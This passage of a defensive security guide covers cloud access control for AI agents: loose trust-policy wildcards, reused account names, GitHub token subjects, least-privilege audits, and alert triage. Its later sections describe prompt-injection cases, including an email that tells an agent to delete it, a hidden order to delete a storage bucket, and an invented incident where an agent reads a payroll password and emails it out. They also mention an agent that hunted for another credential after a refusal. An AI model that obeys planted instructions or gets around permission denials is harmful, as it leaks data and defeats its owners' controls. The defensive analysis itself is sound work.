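| `repo:northwind*` | Also repositories in a different organisation called "northwind-tools" |
| `*` | Any repository on GitHub |

In the second and fourth patterns, a delimiter (a colon or slash) marks where the name ends. The third and fifth patterns leave it out, so they also accept longer names. *Abusing misconfigured OIDC authentication in cloud environments* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2024) gives the example of `repo:DataDog*`, which accepts subjects from any organisation whose name begins with "DataDog", even if someone else owns it.

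Even security guides can contain loose name patterns. *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations*, by Rijal, Nipper and Emek, includes a sample policy, presented as secure, that accepts any repository in the organisation whose name starts with a specified prefix. The paper discloses this, and the policy still keeps outsiders out. But anyone who can create a repository in the organisation could give it a name with that prefix and use the role.

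Alert rules need the delimiter too. Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023) provides a query for finding outside organisations' workflows that have successfully used a company's roles. It ignores any subject that begins with the company's GitHub name followed by a slash. Without the slash, Northwind's version of the query would also ignore workflows from "northwind-tools", the organisation that a loose trust policy might have let in.

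### How many roles have this fault

The published figures don't show how common the missing delimiter is. Datadog Security Labs searched public files on GitHub and collected more than 500 role identifiers from over 275 Amazon accounts. It then tested whether an unrelated workflow could use the roles and succeeded with "a number of" them, but it doesn't say how many.

In a 2024 talk, Tafani-Dereeper said this kind of scan had found "dozens of vulnerable roles". These roles probably accepted any GitHub repository, because the scan used a token from the researchers' own repository, which would not match a pattern like `repo:northwind*`. The number of roles with a missing delimiter could be larger or smaller than the number found.

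Datadog Security Labs reports that since June 2025 AWS has blocked the creation of roles with a vulnerable trust policy, though existing roles can still be vulnerable. According to an error message in Tafani-Dereeper's slides, the policy must have a condition on the subject that is "not scoped to all". The pattern `repo:northwind*` doesn't match every subject, so such a check might well accept it. Tafani-Dereeper also warns that some misconfigurations still get through.

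### When a new account takes an old name

After an account is deleted, a new account can sometimes take exactly the same name. Edit distance can't distinguish the two names because it is zero. Whether the new account gets the old one's permissions depends on whether the provider ties permissions to the name or to a unique ID that a later account doesn't inherit.

On Google Cloud, a new service account that reuses a deleted account's name gets none of the deleted account's roles. *Delete and undelete service accounts* explains that each account has its own 21-digit numeric ID. The deleted account's entries can remain in access policies for up to 60 days, but Google marks them with "deleted:" and adds the numeric ID. An administrator can usually restore the deleted account within 30 days, unless a new account has taken its name.

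Google Cloud identifies a service account by its email address, and the audit log's main caller field also holds an email address. A detector that uses this address to look up an account's history will still give the new account the old one's baseline. Access policies don't show live accounts' numeric IDs either, so a reviewer who reads only the policy sees the same address as before. A team can use the records of account creation and deletion to find when the change took place and start a new baseline.

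Amazon's cloud, AWS, protects only some policies against reused names. If a trust policy names a particular role, AWS converts the name to a unique ID when it saves the policy. AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, explains that this stops a new role from inheriting a deleted role's access. An ID beginning with "AROA" in the displayed policy is a sign that someone has deleted the role. Frichette describes a drawback in *Why Recreating an IAM Role Doesn't Restore Trust*. If an administrator deletes and recreates a role, other accounts no longer trust it, even though it looks identical.

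This protection doesn't extend to policies that compare names as text. AWS's *Use user IDs in IAM policies for access control and automation* gives the example of John Doe, whose username is "j.doe". After he leaves, the company gives the same username to Jane Doe, and policies that refer to the username give her all his permissions. AWS recommends using the unique user ID instead. A wildcard such as `agent-billing*` has the same weakness because it also compares names as text.

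In Microsoft's cloud, permissions belong to a service principal's object ID, so a new service principal that reuses an earlier one's display name starts without its permissions. Two service principals can also have the same display name at the same time, so a reviewer has to check the ID to know which one a policy refers to.

### Reused names on GitHub

The problem was worse on GitHub, because until 2026 the default token subject contained only names. If a company deleted its GitHub organisation, someone else could eventually register its name and create a repository with the same name as the old one. Their workflows would then get tokens with the same subject as before, and a cloud role that required an exact match would accept them.

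Skverer (2026), in *Sub:jugation*, measured how often companies leave this opening. Skverer examined cloud accounts that trusted GitHub workflows and checked whether the trusted organisations and users still existed. In Amazon trust policies, 14% of the names were unregistered and available, compared with 24% in Azure. On average, each deleted name had more than 12 cloud accounts that trusted one of its repositories.

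These figures come from the customers of Astrix, a security company that sells a product for finding such accounts, so other companies may have different rates. The 14% is a share of GitHub names, not of roles. To use an available name, someone would also need to identify a cloud role that trusts it, although Skverer found that some public workflow files reveal the role.

GitHub (2026) responded by adding permanent numeric IDs to the subject. A workflow's subject might now be `repo:octocat@123456/my-repo@456789:ref:refs/heads/main`. Repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026 get this format automatically. Others keep the previous format unless their owners switch.

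If someone takes over an old name and creates a repository today, its subject will contain new IDs, so an exact match written for the old format will reject it. But such a repository may still use the old format if it was created before the July deadline. The new format also doesn't fix patterns that lack a delimiter after the name. For example, `repo:northwind*` still accepts `repo:northwind-tools@789/...`, because the subject begins with `repo:northwind`.

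GitHub's first attempt, in April 2026, also had a delimiter problem. It joined each name and ID with a hyphen, as in "octocat-123456". Since GitHub names may contain hyphens, a different organisation could register "octocat-123456" as its whole name, and a cloud provider that compared the text could not distinguish it from the original. BoostSecurity Labs' *Sleeper Squats* says that its researcher reported the flaw and that at least one other person noticed it. GitHub withdrew the feature after about a day and later replaced the hyphen with "@", which its names can't contain. BoostSecurity Labs reports no evidence that anyone was harmed.

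The change can also break legitimate access. If Northwind renames a repository, the subject switches to the new format and no longer matches the old trust policy. EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra*, a site that reproduces Microsoft's notices, says organisations must migrate by late July 2026 to prevent this. That requirement seems too strong for repositories that nobody renames or transfers, because GitHub says it will leave existing repositories as they are. Switching is still sensible because it removes the dependence on names.

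### Exact matches

The simplest fix for a loose pattern is to write out the full name. Datadog Security Labs' *IAM role can be assumed by any GitHub Action* gives a sample policy that requires an exact match for the organisation, repository and branch. For the billing agents, the owner would list each approved account, so the policy would grant nothing to "agent-billing-sync".

Exact matches take more work because someone has to edit the policy for each new regional agent, which is probably why the owner used a wildcard. With GitHub, the end of the subject can refer to a branch, a deployment environment or a pull request, so a repository with several kinds of workflow may need several entries. A wildcard after the colon that follows the repository name is a reasonable compromise if every workflow in that repository should have access.

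A reviewer should check the policy in the cloud as well as the code that created it. According to *No keys attached*, the UK's Government Digital Service had written an exact match for one branch of one repository. But the code contained two conditions under the same heading, and Terraform, which turned the code into a policy, kept only the last one and silently dropped the check on the repository. The resulting role accepted workflows from anywhere on GitHub. The team fixed it within 26 hours of the report.

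### Unique identifiers

Unique identifiers solve the problem of reused names and also help with baselines and alert exceptions. An exception tied to the ID of "agent-billing" would not apply to "agent-billing-sync", or to a later account called "agent-billing". GitHub's tokens have had separate fields for the repository's ID and its owner's ID since January 2023 (GitHub, 2023). TrustFix, which sells tools for checking trust policies, advises adding both IDs to Amazon trust policies alongside the existing subject. PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, already ignores the subject and checks the owner's ID, according to BoostSecurity Labs.

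IDs still need an exact comparison. Amazon's build service, CodeBuild, let owners list the GitHub user IDs whose changes could start a build. Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes four of Amazon's own repositories where the filter accepted any ID that contained an approved one. Such a filter for user 12345 would also accept user 9123456. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) confirms that the fault could have let someone gain administrative permissions over the repositories. Amazon corrected the filters within 48 hours of the report and found no sign that anyone except the researchers had used the fault.

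A policy that contains only a 21-digit ID is also hard to review, because the reviewer gets little idea of what the account does and can easily miss a wrong digit. It's better to show the name and ID together and let software compare the IDs. But an ID only identifies an account. "agent-billing-sync" has a valid ID of its own, so somebody still has to decide whether the company wants that account.

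### Control over who can create and name accounts

A company can reduce the number of unapproved accounts by limiting who can create them. On Google Cloud, this includes checking for basic roles, which are broad and include permissions to manage service accounts. Google Cloud advises against granting them in production. An engineer who received one for another reason may be able to create "agent-billing-sync" even though nobody decided to allow it.

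A limit on who can create accounts depends on the people and systems that keep that right. Someone who steals an administrator's credential can create an account, and so can an authorised engineer who skips the approval step. The limit also leaves existing accounts in place, so MITRE ATT&CK recommends auditing accounts to make sure each has a defined purpose.

The company could allow only its approval system to create accounts that begin with "agent-", so that people who see the prefix have some reason to believe the account was approved. This works only if software enforces the rule, because a written convention wouldn't stop someone from using the prefix to make an unapproved account look approved. The company would also need to review every older account that already has the prefix.

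Old names need the same care. On Google Cloud, an administrator can disable an account instead of deleting it, which prevents anyone else in the project from taking its name. For an abandoned GitHub name, Skverer recommends either regaining control of it or removing the cloud account that trusts it. Removing the account seems better if no workflow needs the access, since the company then doesn't have to keep the name indefinitely.

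A company can't reserve every similar name on a public service. If Northwind registered "northwind-tools" on GitHub, someone else could still register a name with a different suffix. Datadog Security Labs describes a stronger option for companies with GitHub's enterprise product. They can give their tokens a company-specific issuer, the field that identifies who produced the token, and make their cloud roles accept only that issuer. A role would then reject an outside organisation's workflow even if the workflow's subject matched a loose pattern. The pattern could still admit the wrong repository from inside the company.

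## Comparing granted access with observed use

Matching on an exact name or ID keeps look-alike accounts out of a policy, but the accounts the policy covers may still have far more access than they need. An owner can check for this by comparing the methods each account is allowed to call with those it has called and those its work requires.

The comparison usually shows that accounts have more permissions than they use. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. They also explain that excess permissions persist because the people and programs that hold them mostly never use them, so nobody notices.

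The audit has five steps:

1. List every account by its unique identifier, with an owner and a purpose.
2. Expand the account's roles, groups and wildcards into its granted set.
3. Extract its used set from the logs.
4. Write down its approved set.
5. Compare the sets and decide what to do about each mismatch.

### The register of accounts

The first step should begin with the provider's list of accounts. If the company began with its own records, it would review only the accounts it already knew about. Someone then fills in an owner and a purpose for each account. With invented IDs, shortened for readability, the result might look like this:

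| ID | Name | Owner | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1042 | `agent-billing` | Billing manager | Answers questions about invoices |
| 1077 | `agent-billing-eu` | Billing manager | Does the same for European customers |
| 1123 | `agent-billing-sync` | Unknown | Unknown |

Nobody can name an owner for account 1123, so the team has to find out who created it. They can do this even if the account has never made a call and nobody has noticed that its name resembles another account's.

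Some callers won't be on the provider's list. A GitHub workflow can use one of the company's roles without having its own account with the provider, and a deleted account's calls may remain in the logs after the account is gone from the list. The team should therefore also check every caller in the logs against the register.

Microsoft's inventory of non-human identities, currently in preview, can help with this step. It covers applications in Entra ID, Google Workspace and Salesforce, and service accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's older directory for company networks. It counts identities that are unused or have too many privileges. A separate Microsoft assessment lists Active Directory service accounts inactive for 180 days. Neither tool can supply an account's purpose, so a person has to provide it.

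### Expanding grants into methods

Policies rarely list methods one by one. Suppose "agent-billing" gets its 120 methods from three places:

| Source | Methods it allows | Methods it adds to the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A role for handling invoices | 30 | 30 |
| A role held by the "finance-tools" group | 60 | 50 |
| A wildcard for every storage method | 40 | 40 |

Somebody probably added the agent to the group for the sake of a few methods, and it received the others as well.

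The granted set can change without anyone at the company editing a policy. A wildcard covers new methods as soon as the provider introduces them. Google regularly adds permissions to its predefined roles and removes others, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*. The team should recompute the granted set at every audit instead of reusing the last one.

An account can also have access through other accounts. If "agent-billing" is allowed to impersonate a payroll account, it can do whatever the payroll account can do, even though none of those permissions appear in its own roles. Google Cloud flags service accounts that can impersonate accounts in another project, because a chain of such permissions can extend an account's access from one project to the next.

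The team should record the resource as well as the method where it can. If only the method is recorded, an agent that is allowed to read every storage bucket but reads only invoices would appear to have no unused access. Surapani and colleagues also recommend applying least privilege to a call's arguments, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment, and to how much data the model gets back.

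### Extracting the used set

The used set should contain only methods the account called successfully. Refused calls go in a separate list, as they do in a baseline. The team should note how many times the account called each method, which logs were switched on and the dates they cover.

Missing logs are the most dangerous source of error in this comparison. If the Data Access log was off, the API method the agent uses to read invoices would look unused, and removing that permission would stop the agent from doing its main job. Methods whose calls wouldn't appear in the log should be recorded as "unknown" rather than "unused".

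### Adding the approved set

The owner should write the approved set from the agent's tasks and the code of its tools, preferably before seeing the used set, because an owner who starts with a list of what the agent did may approve everything on it.

In the running example, the billing manager approves 30 methods. Assuming the logs were complete, the comparison gives four groups:

| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
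| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used in the last 90 days | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not used in the last 90 days | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Total | 30 | 90 | 120 |

Without an approved set, all 100 unused methods would be candidates for removal and all 20 used ones would stay. The approved set changes the decision for 14 of the 120 methods.

The 88 methods in the bottom right are the easiest to deal with because the agent hasn't used them and its owner sees no need for them. The company can remove the agent's permission to call them in stages, starting with the most dangerous, and keep a copy of the old policy in case the owner forgot a task that requires some of them.

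The 12 approved methods that the agent didn't use need a closer look. The owner may have approved them for occasional work, or for a task that the agent stopped doing long ago.

### Used but not approved

The two unapproved methods that the account used could have different explanations. Suppose one exported the whole customer list, and the agent called it once, just after an ordinary lookup failed. That would fit an agent's habit of choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs. Suppose the other copied invoices to a second bucket at 2 a.m. every night, which looks more like another program using the account. The owner might approve the nightly copy, ideally under a separate account, and remove access to the export.

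A policy generated from the log would have kept both, along with any permission an attacker used during the 90 days. Past use shows only that something made the call, so a person still has to decide whether the account should be able to make it again.

The access an agent needs can also change while its log stays the same. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that a company shouldn't assume an agent's authority is still justified after its model, prompt or tools change, even if its identity and credentials stay the same. Shajari tested the proposed system only in simulated trading scenarios, but the same caution applies to an audit whose log comes mostly from an agent's previous model.

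Unapproved access by AI agents appears to be common, though the evidence is a vendor's survey. 1Password, which sells password and credential management, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that agents reached unapproved data at about four in ten organisations, and that across the survey they accessed roughly twice as much data as had been approved. Among developers who use agents, 33% reported a breach or security incident tied to non-human identities with too many privileges.

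These figures are self-reported and come from a company building a product to control agents' credentials. The "twice as much" figure is the hardest to trust, because a respondent would need something like the audit above to know it. One respondent, a network administrator, said their company's audit trails for non-human accounts were "basically nonexistent".

### Attempted but denied

A refused call can mean that the owner approved a method but nobody granted access to it, so some of the agent's work is failing. In that case, the same method usually fails at the same point in the same task. A refused call can also come from a model calling a tool unnecessarily, or from someone testing a stolen credential.

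Refused calls are worth reviewing even when nobody suspects misuse. The same administrator told 1Password that an agent had used an expired credential, and that nobody knew until it contributed to a major outage. Help Net Security gives no technical details, but if the systems were rejecting the credential, a regular check of failed calls might have revealed the problem earlier.

### Rare work and the 90-day window

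The agent called nine of the 20 used methods only once, so the window probably missed others that the agent occasionally needs. If the company removed access to all 100 unused methods, roughly one call would fail every ten days at first, according to the Good–Turing estimate.

That estimate leaves out seasonal jobs. Suppose the billing agent closes the year's accounts every 2 January, using six methods it needs at no other time. These six are among the 12 methods that the manager approved and the agent didn't use. A 90-day log includes the job only if the audit takes place in the 90 days after it. On the other 275 days of the year, the six methods look unused.

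An audit in October that relied only on the log would therefore remove these permissions, and nobody would notice until the job ran in January. The job might read the year's invoices, create an archive and then fail when it tried to lock the archive against changes. Someone would have to restore the permissions and work out which steps had finished, during one of the billing team's busiest weeks.

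A 180-day log would still miss the yearly job about half the time, but a log of 366 days or more would always include it. Keeping a log that long can be expensive, but an auditor needs only the date the agent last used each method, which takes little space. Even a long log can't show a method that the agent will need for the first time next year.

### Removal, temporary grants and approval on request

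The owner has several ways to handle the six year-end methods:

| Choice | When misuse could succeed | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the permissions in place | On any day | Someone must notice and act on an alert |
| Remove them | Never through these grants | The job fails until someone restores them |
| Grant them from 1 to 3 January | On three days a year | The job fails if it slips to 4 January |
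| Grant them when a person approves a request | Whenever someone approves a bad request | The job waits for an answer |

A temporary grant suits the year-end job because its date is known. It cuts the time a thief could use the six methods from 365 days a year to three. Approval on request is better for work that can't be scheduled, such as correcting a customer's tax number after a complaint. Approval depends on the reviewer's attention, so it works best for methods the agent rarely needs. If a method is harmless, letting the agent keep access may be less work than either.

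*AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, part of AWS's guidance for building agents, recommends just-in-time access for elevated permissions and temporary credentials for agents. Just-in-time access reduces what an agent can do once the elevated permissions expire. A credential that expires after an hour only limits how long a stolen copy works, because the agent then gets a new credential with the same permissions.

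Surapani and colleagues advise judging a least-privilege mechanism by its false denials and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks it prevents. For the billing agent, that would mean counting the legitimate tasks that fail and the requests someone has to approve. If either number is high, people will probably ask for the old permissions back.

### What Amazon's tools record

Cloud providers' tools can automate part of this comparison, but they differ in how much history they cover and which activity counts as use.

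| Tool | Look-back period | Level of detail | Important gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's last-accessed information | At least 400 days for services | Services, and some management actions | Reads of stored data by method; access through resource policies |
| Amazon's Access Analyzer | A specified window | Services, and some individual actions | Access through policies not attached to the role |
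| Amazon's Security Hub | 90 days, fixed | Roles, keys, passwords and actions | Jobs that run less than once in 90 days |
| Google's role recommendations | Up to 90 days | Individual permissions | Grants with conditions; most service agents' roles |
| Microsoft's Defender for Cloud | 90 days | Unused role assignments | Accounts under 90 days old; some software identities in Amazon's cloud |

Amazon's last-accessed information shows when an account last tried to use each service. The history covers at least 400 days, which is long enough to include a yearly job. For some services, it also shows the last use of individual management actions, such as creating or deleting a resource. It doesn't show the last use of data events, such as reading a stored file, for any service. An owner could therefore see that the billing agent uses the storage service, but not whether it reads files there.

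The service-level data counts refused attempts as access. AWS warns that an unexpected entry doesn't prove a compromise, because the request may have been denied, and refers customers to the CloudTrail log for the outcome. An owner who treated every entry as real use might keep the agent's permission for a service it had tried once and never reached.

The tool also leaves out `iam:PassRole`, which lets an account pass a role to an Amazon service. This gap is serious because an account can sometimes use a powerful role this way without having the role's permissions itself. The owner has to check the policies for `iam:PassRole`.

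The AWS report covers only services allowed by the account's own policies. It excludes access granted by a resource's policy, such as the wildcard that gave "agent-billing-sync" access to the invoice bucket. The report for "agent-billing-sync" could therefore be empty while the account was reading invoices.

Access Analyzer uses similar information to list unused roles, keys and permissions. It has the same limitation, because its check for unused permissions considers only the policies attached to a role. But AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes a separate check that starts with a resource and finds every role or user in the organisation that could access it. If the company ran that check on the invoice bucket, the look-alike account should appear. Amazon charges for both checks.

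Security Hub, another Amazon service, includes a version of the unused-access check at no extra cost. It can also suggest a replacement policy that keeps only the permissions an account has used. The look-back period is fixed at 90 days, so a policy suggested in October would probably leave out the billing agent's year-end methods.

AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* also says that the service re-evaluates its findings every 24 hours and automatically closes a finding once someone uses the permission. So if an attacker used one of the billing agent's unused permissions, the finding about it could close. A team could detect such use by keeping a copy of the findings and investigating any that close without a policy change.

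### What Google's and Microsoft's tools record

Google compares an account's permissions with those it used in the last 90 days, then recommends removing a role or replacing it with one with fewer permissions. By default, Google waits until it has 90 days of data. A customer can shorten the wait to 30 or 60 days for roles granted on a project, but the recommendations may be less accurate. A person has to apply each recommendation.

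To avoid the year-end problem, the tool uses a machine-learning model to predict which unused permissions an account will probably need, based partly on which permissions other accounts use together. If companies that archive invoices usually also lock the archive, the model might keep the billing agent's locking permission. It could also keep a permission the agent will never need. Google doesn't report how often either happens.

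Google Cloud lets software test whether it holds certain permissions, and counts every permission tested as used. A program that tests its own access, whether the owner or an attacker runs it, could therefore make dozens of unused permissions look necessary for the next 90 days.

Google's tool produces no findings about grants with conditions. An expiry date is a condition in Google Cloud, so the tool would miss a temporary grant for the year-end job. It also does not cover older access lists on individual resources. It makes recommendations for the service agents that Google creates only if they hold one of the three broadest roles (Owner, Editor or Viewer), so it might miss excessive default permissions like those Unit 42 found if they came from a narrower role.

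An account may still have excess permissions after the customer accepts a recommendation. Google can suggest a custom role containing only the recommended permissions, but the customer then has to maintain it. A predefined role takes less work but may include many permissions the account has never used.

Microsoft used to sell a dedicated multi-cloud product for comparing permissions with use, which the industry calls cloud infrastructure entitlement management (CIEM). Miller (2025), in *Entra Permissions Management to Be Retired*, reports that the product is no longer supported and has no direct replacement. When Microsoft announced the retirement, Goldstein (2025), in *The Future of CIEM in Microsoft Defender for Cloud*, said that permission analysis would continue in Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's broader cloud-security product.

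In December 2025, Microsoft announced new rules for that analysis. Defender for Cloud would judge inactivity by unused role assignments instead of sign-ins, look back 90 days instead of 45, and skip identities created within the last 90 days. It would also drop a score called the Permissions Creep Index. Microsoft described these changes as upcoming, so customers should check which rules their recommendations follow.

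For Amazon's cloud, Microsoft's new inactivity check excludes "serverless and compute identities", meaning those attached to running programs. Agents there will often have this kind of identity, so the check will often miss them. Microsoft has also begun a preview that adds CloudTrail management events to the analysis, which should improve coverage of administrative actions but not of reads from storage.

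### Ranking changes to permissions

An audit describes permissions on one day, but administrators keep changing them. A large company may have too many changes to review each one closely. How much attention a change deserves can also depend on who made it and how.

*Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (Elsharkawy, 2026) tested how much context adds to risk scoring for identity and access management (IAM) policies. The study used 534 observations from controlled runs in an Amazon research account, including attaching an administrator policy and removing a limit on permissions. Three versions of a model predicted how urgently an analyst should review each event. The first used only the policy and the access it gave. The second also used the surrounding environment, such as which administrator roles existed. The third also used behaviour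 from CloudTrail, including errors, client software and whether the user had signed in with a second factor.

| Information in the model | Average error in score | Rank correlation | Urgent cases in top 25 | Urgent cases in top 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | 4.89 | 0.40 | 20 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Policy and environment | 4.53 | 0.57 | 20 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Policy, environment and behaviour | 1.27 | 0.97 | 24 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

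The most direct test used 207 pairs of events with the same policy and environment but different behaviour. The full model gave the suspicious event a higher score in 200 pairs. The policy-only model gave both events the same score in every pair because its inputs were identical.

In one pair of events, someone attached an administrator policy. The full model scored the event 16.3 when an established role made the change through Amazon's website with a second factor, and 24.1 when the change came from unfamiliar software without a second factor, after several failed lookups. The model adds a separate contribution for each feature, so a reviewer can see which details raised the score.

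The size of the improvement is less informative than it looks. An algorithm, not human analysts, set the "correct" scores using details of sign-ins and timing, so a model with behavioural data was bound to predict them better than one without. The full model also wasn't always best. If an analyst could review 50 events, the version without behavioural data would have found all 30 urgent cases, while the full model would have missed two.

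The study also can't show how useful a first-seen rule would be. Its feature for an account's first use of an action had the same value in every observation, so Elsharkawy removed it. The model tended to underrate attackers who spaced out their calls, and it overrated administrators who used unfamiliar tools for routine maintenance. An agent that tries a new tool could cause the same kind of false alarm, though the study didn't test agents.

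### Deriving permissions from a plan

The provider tools infer which permissions an account needs mainly from what accounts did in the past. An agent's needs could also be inferred from the calls it plans to make for its current task. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that works out the smallest set of permissions for such a plan and asks the user to approve it.

MiniScope is for agents that act on a user's behalf in services such as Gmail and Slack. These services group their API methods into scopes, and a token with a given scope can call every method in the group. MiniScope reads the groups from each service's public documentation. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope chooses scopes by solving this problem:

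minimise Σ cₛxₛ, so that at least one chosen scope allows each planned call

Here xₛ is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope s and 0 otherwise, and cₛ is the number of methods the scope allows. MiniScope searches for the combination of scopes that covers the plan with the smallest total cₛ.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call can grant more access overall than choosing one scope that covers several calls. In an invented example, an agent plans to read a calendar event and a calendar setting. The narrowest scope for events allows four methods and the narrowest for settings allows three, so together they allow seven. A single read-only scope that covers both calls might allow only six. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be authorized by any of several scopes.

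If the plan needs a new scope, the user can refuse it or allow it once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope then checks each call before forwarding it. The agent never holds the user's real credential, so it can't obtain the credential with a harmless plan and then use it for something else.

Zhu and colleagues describe an email containing an instruction for the agent to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, which requires a broader Gmail scope, so MiniScope prompts the user to approve that scope. The user, who wanted only a reply, can refuse. MiniScope wouldn't show the prompt if the user had already allowed the scope permanently. It also can't stop a hidden instruction that needs only the permissions the agent already has.

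The evaluation used the real methods and scopes of ten applications, with 32 to 247 methods each, but a language model wrote the users' requests. Zhu and colleagues also asked five language models to pick the smallest set of scopes for the same plans. Three proprietary models from 2025 matched MiniScope's choice for 70% to 83% of requests, and two open models matched it for 20% to 34%. MiniScope's checks added 1% to 6% to the time a request took.

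MiniScope's answer served as the standard in that comparison, so no other method could score higher. Its definition of "smallest" is also debatable, because it gives permission to delete a file the same weight as permission to list one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Two permissions can each be enough for a task without either containing the other, and someone then has to decide which is safer.

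The check on real products is more persuasive. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for their connections to other services with what the advertised features needed. Six connections asked for too much:

| Connection | Methods requested | Methods needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT to Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT to Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT to Notion | 32 | 13 |
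| ChatGPT to Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude to Google's file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude to Notion | 32 | 29 |

In 2025, ChatGPT's connections to Gmail and Google Calendar could change and delete items, although the advertised features only read them. The companies may have changed these permissions since.

The burden on users is harder to judge because no real people took part. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, simulated users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. When a language model played the user, it had to confirm about a quarter as many requests as it would have if each method needed separate approval. MiniScope assumes users decide correctly, which the evaluation didn't test.

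A company could apply this approach to service accounts by treating the 30 approved API methods as the plan and the provider's roles as the scopes, then looking for the least permissive combination of roles that covers those methods. This would avoid the weakness of relying on past calls, but the result would depend on the quality of the owner's list.

### From an alert to a denial

Removing an unused permission prevents its later misuse. Suppose a hidden instruction tells the billing agent to delete a storage bucket, which it has never done. If the account still has the permission, the provider deletes the bucket, and a first-seen rule may raise an alert a few minutes later. If the company has removed the permission, the provider refuses the call, whether or not anyone reads the alert.

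Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* argues for limiting what agents can do before trying to detect misuse, because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however well it evades detection. Limiting access matters most when damage happens too fast for anyone to respond, as in the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

Before the audit, a thief with the billing agent's key could have called 100 methods the account hadn't used in the last 90 days. Once the company removes 88 of them and makes the six year-end methods temporary, the thief could call only six of them on most days. An alert about one of those six also deserves a quicker look, because the owner has a short list of tasks that could explain it.

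Refused calls can also reveal misuse. The provider may record them, and an attempt to call a method the owner has never approved is a useful warning. The first-seen rule described earlier covers only successful calls, so the company needs a separate rule for refused ones.

When the provider refuses a call, an agent may look for another credential, as the PocketOS agent did, according to Crane. Removing permissions from the agent's own account doesn't limit what that credential can do. The company also has to keep other credentials out of the files an agent can read, and make sure the agent can't change its own permissions or act as a more powerful account.

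The audit also leaves the agent's everyday permissions in place, so a thief with its key could still read invoices.

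## Deciding what a flagged call means and how to respond

Even an account with few spare permissions will sometimes make a call that raises an alert, and someone has to decide what the call means. Suppose the company runs "agent-billing" on Google Cloud and logs reads of stored data. Before the permission audit is finished, the account reads the payroll system's password from the company's secret store for the first time. The call succeeds, and a first-seen rule raises an alert.

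### Five questions about one alert

The team can work through these questions in order:

1. Is this the approved account, judged by its unique identifier?
2. Did the call come from the agent's usual workload (the program and server that normally run it)?
3. Had the model, the prompt or the tools changed?
4. Did a recorded task require the call?
5. Did the call succeed, and what followed?

The log entry gives the account's email address, so the team looks up the identifier behind that address and compares it with the register of accounts. It should also check whether anyone has recently deleted and recreated the account, since a reused name alone could explain the alert. If the caller is "agent-billing-sync", the team has an unapproved account to investigate, and the billing agent's history is irrelevant.

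The network address, client software and key name help answer the second question. If the agent normally gets short-lived tokens from its server and has no key of its own, any key name in the entry is suspicious. Google's alert for an agent's unauthorised call also includes an identifier for the agent's deployment, as the Google Cloud example shows. An unfamiliar address doesn't prove theft, because an engineer may have moved the agent to a new server. A thief could also be working from the agent's own server, in which case the address would be familiar.

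If the call came from an unfamiliar place and nobody can immediately explain it, the team should restrict the account before answering the remaining questions. Otherwise, a thief could use the password while the team looks for the deployment record.

A recent change can explain a new call without justifying it. If an engineer added a payroll tool an hour earlier, the team still needs to know who approved it. The billing manager is a better judge of the fourth question than the security team, because the manager knows whether answering a question about an invoice could ever require the payroll password.

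Since the call succeeded, the team has to find out what the caller did next. Google Cloud advises searching for every call the identity made during the incident, including calls it made through other accounts. It also recommends checking for new service account keys, user accounts and SSH keys (credentials for logging in to servers), which could let an intruder return later. The payroll system's own log matters too, because the cloud log may record only that the account read the password, not where anyone used it. If the provider had refused the call, the password would be safe, but the cause would still matter.

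The answers point to different causes:

| Where the call came from | What the agent's trace contains | What else the team finds | Most likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar address or key | No matching tool request | No record of a server move | Stolen credential |
| Usual workload | A request made soon after the agent opened outside material | The task didn't need the password, and the agent then sent data out | Prompt injection |
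| Usual workload | A request made after other tools failed | The task didn't need the password, and nothing left the company | Agent error |
| Usual workload | A request that fits the task | The owner approved the new work | Legitimate change |
| Usual workload | No matching request in a complete trace | Nothing unusual | Undecided: another program or a thief on the server |
| Usual workload | No trace kept | Nothing unusual | Undecided: almost any cause |

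These causes are likely but unproven. An attacker could plant an instruction that takes effect only when a tool fails, which would look like agent error. The team should therefore read the material the agent opened before deciding that the third row applies.

### Putting the records together

No single record answers all five questions. In this invented case, the team combines three of them into one timeline:

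| Time | Record | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three weeks earlier | Deployment record | Last change to the model, prompt or tools |
| 10:00:05 | Agent's trace | A clerk asks whether a customer's March invoice went out |
| 10:00:11 | Agent's trace | The agent opens an email from the customer |
| 10:00:19 | Agent's trace | The agent requests the payroll password |
| 10:00:20 | Cloud log | "agent-billing" reads the password from its usual address |
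| 10:00:31 | Agent's trace | The agent sends an email to an outside address |

The order of events strongly suggests prompt injection, and the team can check by reading the customer's email. If the team had only the cloud log, it would see one successful read from the usual address, which almost any cause could explain.

The team still needs the cloud log because the trace records only what the agent requested, not calls made by a thief using the account's key elsewhere. Without the deployment record, the team couldn't rule out that someone had given the agent a payroll task that morning.

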